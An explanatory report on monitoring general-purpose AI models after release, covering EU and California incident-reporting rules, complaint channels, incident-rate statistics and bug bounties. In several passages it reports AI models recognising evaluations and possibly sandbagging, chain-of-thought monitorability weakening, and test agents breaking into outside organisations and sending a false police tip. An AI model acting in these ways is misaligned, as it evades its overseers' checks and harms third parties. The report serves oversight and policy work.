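# Monitoring general-purpose AI models after release: incident reports, bug bounties, community evaluations and usage evidence

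## Why models are watched after release, and what the EU Code asks for

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The company that makes such a model and places it on the market (the developer, or "provider" in EU law) tests it before release. After release, people use the model in settings that the developer did not choose and often cannot see. Post-deployment monitoring means gathering information about a model's abilities, behaviour, use and effects after release. Developers and outsiders collect incident reports, pay people to find flaws, run public tests, analyse logs of what users ask, and look for traces of misuse in malware or on internet forums.

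Post-release monitoring began in other industries. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which links population-wide data on a drug's effects with the observations of individual doctors, and can then add a warning label or take the drug off the market. The paper also cites transport accident investigators, whose work has sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. Overall, it concludes that monitoring has been "at least partly effective", and more so where someone is required to act on the findings.

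### Systemic risk and risk tiers

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on model developers for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter (online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) lists three essential characteristics of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model. For example, a model that gives thousands of people competent help in breaking into hospital networks could cause systemic harm, while a chatbot that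 gives one person bad tax advice would not.

The Act uses training compute as a proxy for systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. In a statement published with the final text, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

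Developers that have signed the Code (signatories) must look for systemic risks of any kind, and they must always analyse four specific ones. Cyber offence covers help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, for instance by automating the search for software flaws. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers models that significantly lower the barriers to making or using these weapons, or that make an attack worse. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe and do, particularly over long conversations in which they do not notice the influence.

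These risks can overlap in a single event. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American AI development platform. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that experts saw the break-in as both a loss of control and a use of models for cyberattacks. The four risks also differ in how much evidence they leave. A cyberattack has victims and often leaves malware that investigators can analyse, while a group working quietly towards a biological weapon may leave nothing visible until very late. Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI told Soares that regulators should not neglect biological risks or loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" has occurred.

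Developers decide whether a risk is acceptable by using risk tiers, which are levels defined mainly by what a model can do. Under the Code, the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Suppose a developer sets two tiers for biology. A model at the lower tier can help a novice with a known pathogen, and a model at the higher tier can help an expert with a new pathogen. Tests before release place the model at the lower tier, so the developer adds the safeguards it has prescribed for that tier and releases the model. The decision then depends on two beliefs, that the model is still below the higher tier and that the safeguards still work, and either can become false after release. Signatories must therefore leave a safety margin for later gains in capability, for tests that missed some of what the model can do, and for safeguards that people get around.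 They must also explain to the regulator, in a Model Report, why they judge the model's systemic risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail.

### What tests before release miss

Evaluators seldom test a model exactly as people will use it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than it will have later. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the results. Most tests examine one model on its own, although many important effects arise when models interact with people and with each other. Stein and colleagues add that connecting a model to other tools can extend its capabilities unpredictably. Even a flawless capability test would measure only what a model can do, not how likely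 people are to be harmed.

Tests before release can also miss rare failures because they include too few conversations. If a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and sees no failure of a given kind, it can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 (for *n* clean trials the bound is roughly 3/*n*). At a rate just under that bound, a model that holds 100 million conversations a day would still fail nearly 30,000 times daily. The bound also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Real use provides far more trials than any test programme, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that some consequential failures may be too rare to show up even in routine traffic.

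Safeguards can also fail after release. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. The time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. But several hours is not long for a determined group, and once one person posts a jailbreak, everyone else can use it. A developer that certified its safeguards on release day therefore needs a way to learn if they have since failed.

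The newest difficulty is that models may recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, calls this evaluation awareness, meaning the ability to tell testing from deployment and adapt behaviour accordingly, for instance by acting more safely when tested. It warns that this could undermine test results as evidence, particularly if the model is also capable of deception.

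Evaluators can no longer simply assume that a model under test believes the situation is real. However, a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. How often a model suspects a test during evaluations also does not show how often it suspects one during ordinary work. A model that suspected a test everywhere could not reserve good behaviour for evaluators.

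Developers share this worry. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It also acknowledged that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous capabilities and so be placed in too low a risk tier. OpenAI researchers found that models which often reason about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would expect. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use. This evidence suggests that tests are a decent guide to which of two models behaves better but a poor guide to how often either will misbehave, which has to be checked in real use.

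Monitoring is also getting harder. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind the jailbreak figures, reports from its pre-release tests that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. Monitoring after release is therefore not a full substitute for testing, since a model that can recognise an evaluation may also be able to tell when it is being monitored.

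### Article 55, the Code and the AI Office

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A serious incident is an event involving a model that leads to harm of a kind listed in law, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers turn to the Code for monitoring methods, which the article does not list.

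The opening objectives of the *Code of Practice* (2025) describe it as a guide to demonstrating compliance with Articles 53 and 55, but state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers that do not sign may show compliance by other appropriate means. These developers must still comply with Article 55.

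Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the monitoring commitments. Meta has not signed.

The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises all of them. The obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines, which Soares puts at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

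It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough staff. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the 2027 budget. An office of that size will not do much monitoring itself and must rely heavily on what developers find through their own.

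Article 72 of the same Act also uses the phrase "post-market monitoring", which causes confusion. It applies to the providers of high-risk AI *systems*, which are finished products for sensitive purposes, such as software that ranks job applicants. A recruitment firm that builds such a product on somebody else's model has to monitor the product under Article 72. The model's developer is responsible for systemic risks under Article 55, and the Code's safety chapter concerns only that developer. A company that makes both the model and the high-risk product can have both duties.

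### What Measure 3.5 contains

The Code covers monitoring in Measure 3.5, under the commitment to analyse each systemic risk. Signatories monitor to learn whether a risk might no longer be acceptable under their own tiers and when their Model Report needs an update. The information should also help them estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached so far, though the Code requires only "best efforts" for this purpose.

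The information concerns four things. Capabilities are what the model can do, such as finding software flaws or planning over long periods. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as deceiving, discriminating or resisting changes to its goals. Affordances are what its configuration and surroundings make possible, which depends on the tools it can reach, the computing power behind it, the degree of human oversight and how easily someone can strip its guardrails. Effects are what happens to people and institutions as a result. The distinction is useful in practice because a model's affordances can change suddenly after testing while its capabilities stay the same, for example when a customer connects it to a payment system.

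The measure then lists eleven example methods, some with a few illustrations. In the table below, the methods come from the Code, and the other two columns are an interpretation.

| Example method in Measure 3.5 | What it observes | Mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting end-user feedback | Faults and odd behaviour that ordinary users notice and bother to report | Propensities, effects |
| Reporting channels, which may be anonymous | Concerns from people who might not speak under their own name, such as employees or customers | Any of the four |
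| Incident reporting forms | Harm that has happened or nearly happened, and the events that led to it | Effects |
| Bug bounties (standing offers to pay outsiders who privately report flaws of a stated kind) | Ways round safeguards that skilled people can find | Affordances |
| Community-driven evaluations and public leaderboards | Performance on tasks that outsiders set or judge | Capabilities, propensities |
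| Frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders | Harm to groups who may never use the model themselves | Effects |
| Monitoring software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media | Traces of use and misuse outside the developer's own services | Effects, affordances |
| Supporting scientific study with academia, civil society, regulators or independent researchers | Questions that need careful design, such as whether a model changes people's beliefs | Any of the four |
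| Privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis of inputs and outputs | What people ask for and what the model produces, in bulk | Propensities, effects |
| Collecting information on breaches of use restrictions and the incidents that follow | Known misuse and its consequences | Effects |
| Monitoring aspects that third parties cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought | The model's written reasoning, including signs that it suspects a test | Propensities, capabilities |

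Signatories must "take into account" these examples, which means considering them but not necessarily using them all. A signatory can leave out several and add one of its own, as long as the result is "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The final Code does not set a number of methods for any level of risk, though the December 2024 draft included a target of three for the gravest risks.

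The measure gives signatories less discretion on two points. A signatory that offers products built on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must monitor the model inside those products. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

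### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence that a developer would need to trace a harm back to a model, a classification that Ziosi and colleagues adopted in their review two years later. The three kinds tend to be held by different companies.

Information on model integration and usage shows how many people use a model, in which industries and regions, and through which products. The model host, the company that runs the model on its servers and sells access, usually has this information. Application usage information shows what people do with a particular product, such as whether they ask it to screen CVs or act as a therapist, and how much the product uses tools like a web browser. The maker of the application usually has this information. Information on impacts and incidents covers the consequences of use, from single accidents to shifts in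 employment, and comes from incident reports, surveys of affected people and economic statistics.

One company can hold nearly all of the first two kinds of evidence. OpenAI, for example, develops the model behind ChatGPT, hosts it and runs the application. But when Mistral developed its Mistral Large model, Microsoft hosted it and sold access to application makers, so the evidence was split among at least three companies. Customers also expect confidentiality from their suppliers, which keeps the companies from sharing what they hold.

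Different kinds of evidence about a model's use are worth combining because each is weak alone. Stein and colleagues mention that many employers might come to screen CVs with the same few AI systems. Data on where those systems are integrated would show the concentration but not any harm. Complaints from rejected applicants would suggest a possible harm without identifying its cause, and each employer would see only the complaints it received. Together, the data and complaints could reveal one model's bias across a whole labour market.

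The Code's list covers this scheme unevenly. Most of its methods gather evidence about the use of applications or about impacts. None is designed specifically to find out which industries have integrated a model, and into what, although the Code lists a material change in a model's integrations as a ground for updating a Model Report. Log analysis comes closest, but it works only where the developer can see the logs.

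Ziosi and colleagues find the evidence limited in all three areas. Researchers often have to reconstruct integration data from voluntary reports, surveys and public registries, although Anthropic and OpenAI have released some anonymised statistics. Companies keep application logs inconsistently and rarely to a common standard. Public incident databases are incompatible with one another, and contributing to them is voluntary. Ziosi and colleagues classify how to collect and link the three kinds of evidence systematically as an open problem.

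Monitoring after release is hardest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. If a cloud company hosts the model, that company still processes the usage data. But when thousands of people run it on their own machines, no one has a central record of who uses it or for what, and the developer has to rely on public evidence such as incident reports, malware and forum posts.

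## Incident report forms and reporting channels

The person who notices harm from an AI model often cannot tell which model was involved. Suppose a water company uses an AI agent that a software firm built on another developer's model, and the agent runs the pumps until they burn out. The engineer on duty knows what broke and when. The software firm knows which model the agent was using at the time and has the agent's instructions and logs. Only the model's developer can find out whether a safeguard failed and whether other customers have had the same problem. A regulator needs all of this information, so each party has to add what it knows as the report is passed up to the regulator.

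Under Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice*, signatories track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. They must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also help users, companies that build on the model and other outsiders report incidents to the signatories or to the authorities. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm.

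| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

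The deadline for the first report depends on when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, not when the harm happens. If the engineer calls the software firm on 3 March and the firm writes to the developer on 10 March, the first report is due on 12 March, eleven days after the pumps failed (assuming that burnt-out pumps count as a serious and irreversible disruption). The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has put right what it can and dealt with the remaining systemic risk. If that takes until 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. A reasonably likely link between the model and the harm is enough to require a report, even if the link is indirect. A developer that never learns of an incident has no deadline to meet, which is presumably why the Code also requires signatories to look for incidents.

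The five-day category goes further than the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares with others, covers only the harms in the other three rows of the table. The Code also sets a deadline for a break-in that only exposes a company's confidential files, which is not clearly among those harms.

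### What a useful form records

Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission issued the form on 4 November 2025, with fields in line with Commitment 9. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) also requires incident reports, and it lists only four items that the state's form must include.

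| Item | Commitment 9 | Minimum under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Start and end, or best estimates | Date of the incident |
| Harm | The harm, and the victim or affected group | No separate item |
| Course of events | The chain of events that led to the incident, directly or indirectly | A short, plain description |
| Model | The model involved | No separate item |
| Evidence | Available material on the model's involvement | No separate item |
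| Action | What the developer has done or plans to do, and what it recommends to the authorities | No separate item |
| Root cause | The outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed | No separate item |
| Related patterns | Connected signs from monitoring, such as near misses | No separate item |
| Grounds for reporting | No separate item | Why the incident qualifies |
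| Setting | No separate item | Whether internal use of a model was involved |

The entry for the model is easy to get wrong because developers keep several versions in service, with different tools and safeguards. The Code's glossary uses "model" to cover whichever versions are relevant. If the report on the pumps gives only a brand name, nobody can later work out whether an update in February introduced the fault. A good form therefore has a separate box for the version, which the software firm can usually fill in but the engineer usually cannot.

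Evidence may also be lost before a developer learns of an incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the Commission's form by the law firm act legal, relays the Commission's concern that relevant information is often scattered and that systems may already have overwritten it. If the software firm deletes its logs after a week, the pump agent's instructions will be gone before the developer hears anything. Developers and their customers therefore have to decide what to keep before anything goes wrong. Once signatories have documented an incident, they must keep the records for at least five years.

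The Code allows for slow investigations by letting developers leave the root cause and related patterns out of the first report. That report must include everything else in the left-hand column, or state which facts the developer lacks. act legal points out that the Commission's form has no clear field showing whether a report is the first, an update or the last. The Commission also states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal reserves judgement on whether that will hold in practice, and developers' lawyers may well do the same.

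The EU's draft *Reporting Template* (2025) for high-risk AI systems, which come under separate rules, has two fields that the Code's list lacks. A provider that decides an event is not reportable has to explain why, and a provider that has not reviewed its risk assessment after an incident has to justify that. The first field seems especially worth copying, because a regulator that sees only the reports a developer chose to file cannot check how the developer decided which events to report.

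### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

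The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In that incident a model would have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.
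- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

The last item requires no harm, so California's law is broader than the EU definition on this point, but it is narrower on nearly everything else. For example, a single death resulting from a chatbot's bad medical advice could be reportable under EU law, within ten days, but not under California law.

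Members of the public can also report incidents, using the same confidential online portal as developers, which is described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, Cal OES will publish an anonymised summary each year, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to report. They must also give staff who assess or manage these risks an anonymous internal reporting channel, and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation.

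*A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists the EU, California and, from 2027, New York as jurisdictions that require developers to report AI incidents. New York's law borrows California's definition of an incident. The paper adds that no other jurisdiction requires AI-specific reports. This is too strong, because the paper itself uses crash reports that a US federal agency requires from operators of self-driving cars. The claim is more plausible if limited to general-purpose models.

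They also criticise how reports are handled after they are filed. In the EU, reports on general-purpose models go to the AI Office and reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, and no one is required to combine or publish them. California will publish only an aggregated yearly summary. So even where reporting is compulsory, a hospital or a rival developer may learn little from another organisation's accident.

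### Two incidents from testing and internal use

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that detection can depend heavily on the victim. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* reports that the OpenAI models involved were undergoing an internal test of their cyber capabilities, and that one was a prototype the company did not plan to release. Hugging Face detected the activity on its own systems and stopped it. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

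Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *EU AI regulation enters the "substantive enforcement" phase*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The incident appears to fit the Code's five-day category, and Commitment 9 covers a model's whole lifecycle, but it is less clear whether duties written for models on the market extend to an unreleased prototype.

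California's SB 53 did not cover the break-in. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, regards that as a mistake. Three of the law's four categories of incident require deaths, injuries or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer. A model that breaks into another company without hurting anyone can therefore fall outside all four.

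Anthropic had similar trouble, disclosing on 30 July that three Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to be cut off from the internet (summarised in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*). In October it published a broader report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October.

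Hugging Face is a technology company that monitors its own servers, whereas a public tip line receives many false tips from people, so one more does not look like an AI incident. Shorter legal deadlines would not have helped in Philadelphia. They run from awareness in the EU and from discovery in California, so the two months in which nobody noticed would not have counted. The false tip would probably not have met either law's definition of an incident. It would have been more useful to have logs of what the model did on the internet and someone to read them.

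Both companies' incidents arose in testing or internal use, so "post-deployment" is an awkward word for this kind of monitoring. The Code's term, post-market monitoring, covers the period from when a model is placed on the market until it is retired. A developer that took this literally could start monitoring only at release and miss every incident described here. The duty to report serious incidents is wider than the duty to monitor because it covers the whole lifecycle, and California's form has an item for internal use. It makes sense to start incident reporting as soon as a model can affect anything outside the laboratory, which can be well before release.

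OpenAI has since moved towards this view. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes OpenAI's August 2026 proposal that SB 53 should require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation. Developers would look for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording closely matches the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not obviously have covered the police tip.

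### Who can complain to the AI Office

An incident report describes what happened. A complaint alleges that somebody broke the law, and the AI Office runs three separate channels for allegations.

Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, provided they give their name and contact details. The tool accepts complaints only about AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises, and it excludes complaints about model developers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. The engineer at the water company therefore cannot use it to complain that the model's developer failed to report the incident.

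The software firm can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which is for companies that have built an AI system on somebody else's model and believe the model's developer has breached those articles, including the duty to report serious incidents. The firm has to explain why it qualifies and give reasons for its complaint, with evidence where possible. It cannot stay anonymous, which may put off a small company that depends on the developer for its main product.

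People with a professional connection to a model's developer have the most protection when they report. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from them and lets them answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management among those who qualify. The tool opened in November 2025, but legal protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

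Ordinary users are in the weakest position. They may be the first to notice a harm, but they have no formal complaint channel of their own for holding a model's developer to its duties. They can report the incident to the developer or the authorities and hope that someone follows up.

### What a case can show, and what it cannot

One well-documented case can prove that a path to harm exists. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed that a model under test can break into an outside company. A good report also shows how the harm happened, which safeguard failed and what might have stopped it. Such reports are valuable for rare and severe risks because a regulator cannot wait for a large sample of incidents.

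A case report cannot show how often the harm occurs. Nor can a pile of case reports, unless somebody also knows how much people use the model and what share of cases they report. The relationship is simple:

reports = use × harm rate × share of cases reported

If a developer receives 50 reports of some harm in one year and 100 in the next, while use of the model triples, reports per use have fallen by a third. The harm rate has also fallen by a third if people reported the same share of cases in both years.

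That condition matters because the same 100 reports could also fit other changes in the harm rate. If users have grown tired of the form and now report half the share of cases they used to, the harm rate has risen by a third. If press coverage has made them twice as likely to report, the rate has fallen by two-thirds. Commitment 9 does not solve the problem either, because none of its nine items is a usage figure. The AI Office would have to get that denominator from the developer separately.

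The same weakness is worse in public incident databases. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to fill, held about 1,200 incidents by October 2025, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers cases from news media. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such sources favour sudden, dramatic harms in the English-speaking world and miss slow or diffuse ones. The AI Incident Database also counts near harms as incidents, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm.

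Even counting incidents is difficult. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases in which US chatbots contributed to self-harm and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

Two analyses of chatbots and self-harm reached opposite conclusions about whether the rate of harm was rising. One used incident databases, where matching cases rose between 2024 and 2025 (from 2 to 17 in the AI Incident Database). The estimated number of Americans who used chatbots for emotional support rose only from 64 million to 88 million, so the harm rate appeared to be climbing. The other analysis used figures that OpenAI had published on conversations about suicide and on how well its models handled them. By this estimate, bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from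 60% to 33% because the relevant conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million.

The second analysis is better because it estimates the quantity in question and does not depend on what journalists chose to cover. But it accepts OpenAI's grading of its own models without checking it, and assumes that other companies' chatbots perform about as well. Mengesha and colleagues give it only a 59% chance of being right about the direction of change. A falling rate is also not very reassuring, because the number of bad responses has grown by 1.6 million.

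### Why self-driving cars had usable rates

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrowed methods from disease surveillance, where officials have long had to act on late and incomplete case counts. They try to identify which phase a risk has reached rather than measure it exactly. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to a steady level that safeguards may or may not have brought under control. Each phase calls for a different response, much as in an epidemic.

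The researchers tested this on self-driving cars because California has data close to the truth for comparison. Companies that test these cars on public roads there must report each collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year, or face penalties. The state therefore has a collision count that does not depend on press interest. It also has a natural unit of exposure, autonomous miles driven, and a short list of companies on which it can enforce the rules.

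The AI Incident Database matched this record poorly. Abraham and colleagues compared the two from January 2019 to February 2025 and found that their monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The database never listed more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. Late reporting did not explain the mismatch, since shifting one series by up to six months made little difference. When the researchers assigned each month to a phase, the two sources agreed 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

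From December 2020 to November 2024, the raw number of incidents stayed roughly flat, but the mileage data suggested a decline in incidents per million miles. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incidents people see are due to more driving, not worse driving. However, the evidence for a decline is weak because the trend has a p-value of 0.274. If the true rate had not changed, a slope at least this large would still appear more than a quarter of the time.

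Federal crash data similarly show that even compulsory reports can leave it unclear whether the incident rate is rising or falling when total use is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues report that crashes involving automated driving systems rose from 526 in 2024 to 975 in 2025. Their best estimate is that the cars drove 78 million miles in 2024 and 156 million in 2025, which means crashes per million miles fell slightly, from 6.7 to 6.3. But within their plausible range for the mileage, the rate could also have risen by about 10%.

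General-purpose models have no obvious unit of use comparable to miles driven for cars. A conversation can last ten seconds or ten hours, and an AI agent can do more in one task than a chatbot does in a thousand exchanges. There may be a sensible unit for a particular harm, such as conversations about suicide or attempts to use a company's payment system, and developers that run their own products can count these. Where no company has the count, researchers have to find a proxy. In a second case study, on deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which measures interest in the tools more than their use.

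News headlines rarely include these caveats. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post stating that deepfake fraud was now a default business model. Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the Guardian reported fraud on an "industrial scale" and called the post a study.

### Looking for patterns in many small complaints

Some harms consist of many minor cases. For example, a chatbot may give slightly worse medical advice in one language than in another, without any single case qualifying as a serious incident. Aggregated individual reporting can catch such problems. An organisation invites anyone affected to submit a short report in a standard format, including some basic facts about themselves, and then checks whether particular groups or situations appear more often than expected.

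Incident reporting relies on people noticing things that automated systems miss, and some evidence suggests that they do. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Comparing groups with each other also eases the denominator problem, because the analyst does not need the true number of cases. Suppose Portuguese speakers make up 10% of a chatbot's users but 30% of those who complain about its advice on medicines. Per user, they complain nearly four times as often as everyone else (30/10 divided by 70/90, or about 3.9). Even if they were twice as likely as other users to report the same bad answer, they would still be receiving bad answers almost twice as often. The analyst needs to know only roughly how much the share of cases reported could differ between groups.

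The analyst still needs to know who uses the product, and also has to deal with false alarms. Someone who compares 200 groups and flags any result with a one-in-twenty probability of arising by chance should expect about ten false alarms when nothing is wrong. Repeating the comparison every week produces more. A sensible programme sets a stricter threshold and treats an alarm as a reason to test the model, for example by asking it the same medical questions in both languages. An organised campaign of complaints can also imitate a real pattern, so somebody has to read a sample of the reports.

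For systemic risk, the method has a narrower use in detecting harms that affect many people slightly and that those people can recognise, such as discrimination or a safeguard that stopped working after an update. It will not detect successful manipulation or secret work on a biological weapon.

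## Bug bounties and the reporting of flaws

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find flaws, meaning weaknesses that could lead to harm, and report them privately to the developer. It can reveal a way round a model's safeguards before anyone uses it, while incident reports miss a weakness that a would-be attacker has found but not yet used. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes (Google started its first in 2010), and AI developers now also use them to check whether a model will give dangerous help.

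### From scope to disclosure

The developer first sets the scope, which states what hunters may attack and which failures count. For example, OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March (OpenAI, 2026), accepts attacks in which planted text takes over another person's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. The developer also decides who can take part. Some programmes are open to anyone, while others admit only people the developer has vetted or invited, often under a non-disclosure agreement.

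A reward table lists the payment for each level of severity. In November, OpenAI raised its rewards for ordinary security holes. It now pays up to $30,000 for a critical hole in a core product such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, plus bonuses (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). Better reports earn more because a reliable demonstration shows engineers when someone could exploit the bug and what damage it would do.

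The hunter sends the report privately, usually through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Staff then triage it, which means checking that the flaw is real, new and within scope. Google's (2023) criteria for its AI products exclude flaws the company already knows about and harmful uses that other tools already allow, such as getting an answer anyone could find online.

If the flaw is genuine, engineers fix it and try the attack again. For a confirmed security hole, OpenAI reserves a CVE number, which identifies the hole in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The entry stays private until the last step, when OpenAI discloses the flaw on its website and credits the hunter on request.

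### Which bounties bear on systemic risk

Most security flaws have little to do with systemic risk. A flaw that lets one customer read another's conversations is serious for those customers, but it doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The main exception is a flaw that could let someone steal a model's parameters, because the thief could then run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Bounties for safeguard failures are more directly relevant to systemic risk, especially those for universal jailbreaks in biology or cyber offence. For someone who needs help with every step of making a weapon, a universal jailbreak, which keeps working from one question to the next, is more useful than one that produces a single bad answer.

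The big public programmes exclude jailbreaks, including OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and the dedicated AI programme that Google launched in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google also excludes alignment issues, though it still encourages researchers to report them. A practical reason for such rules is that many jailbreaks only make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find, so paying for each of them would teach the developer very little.

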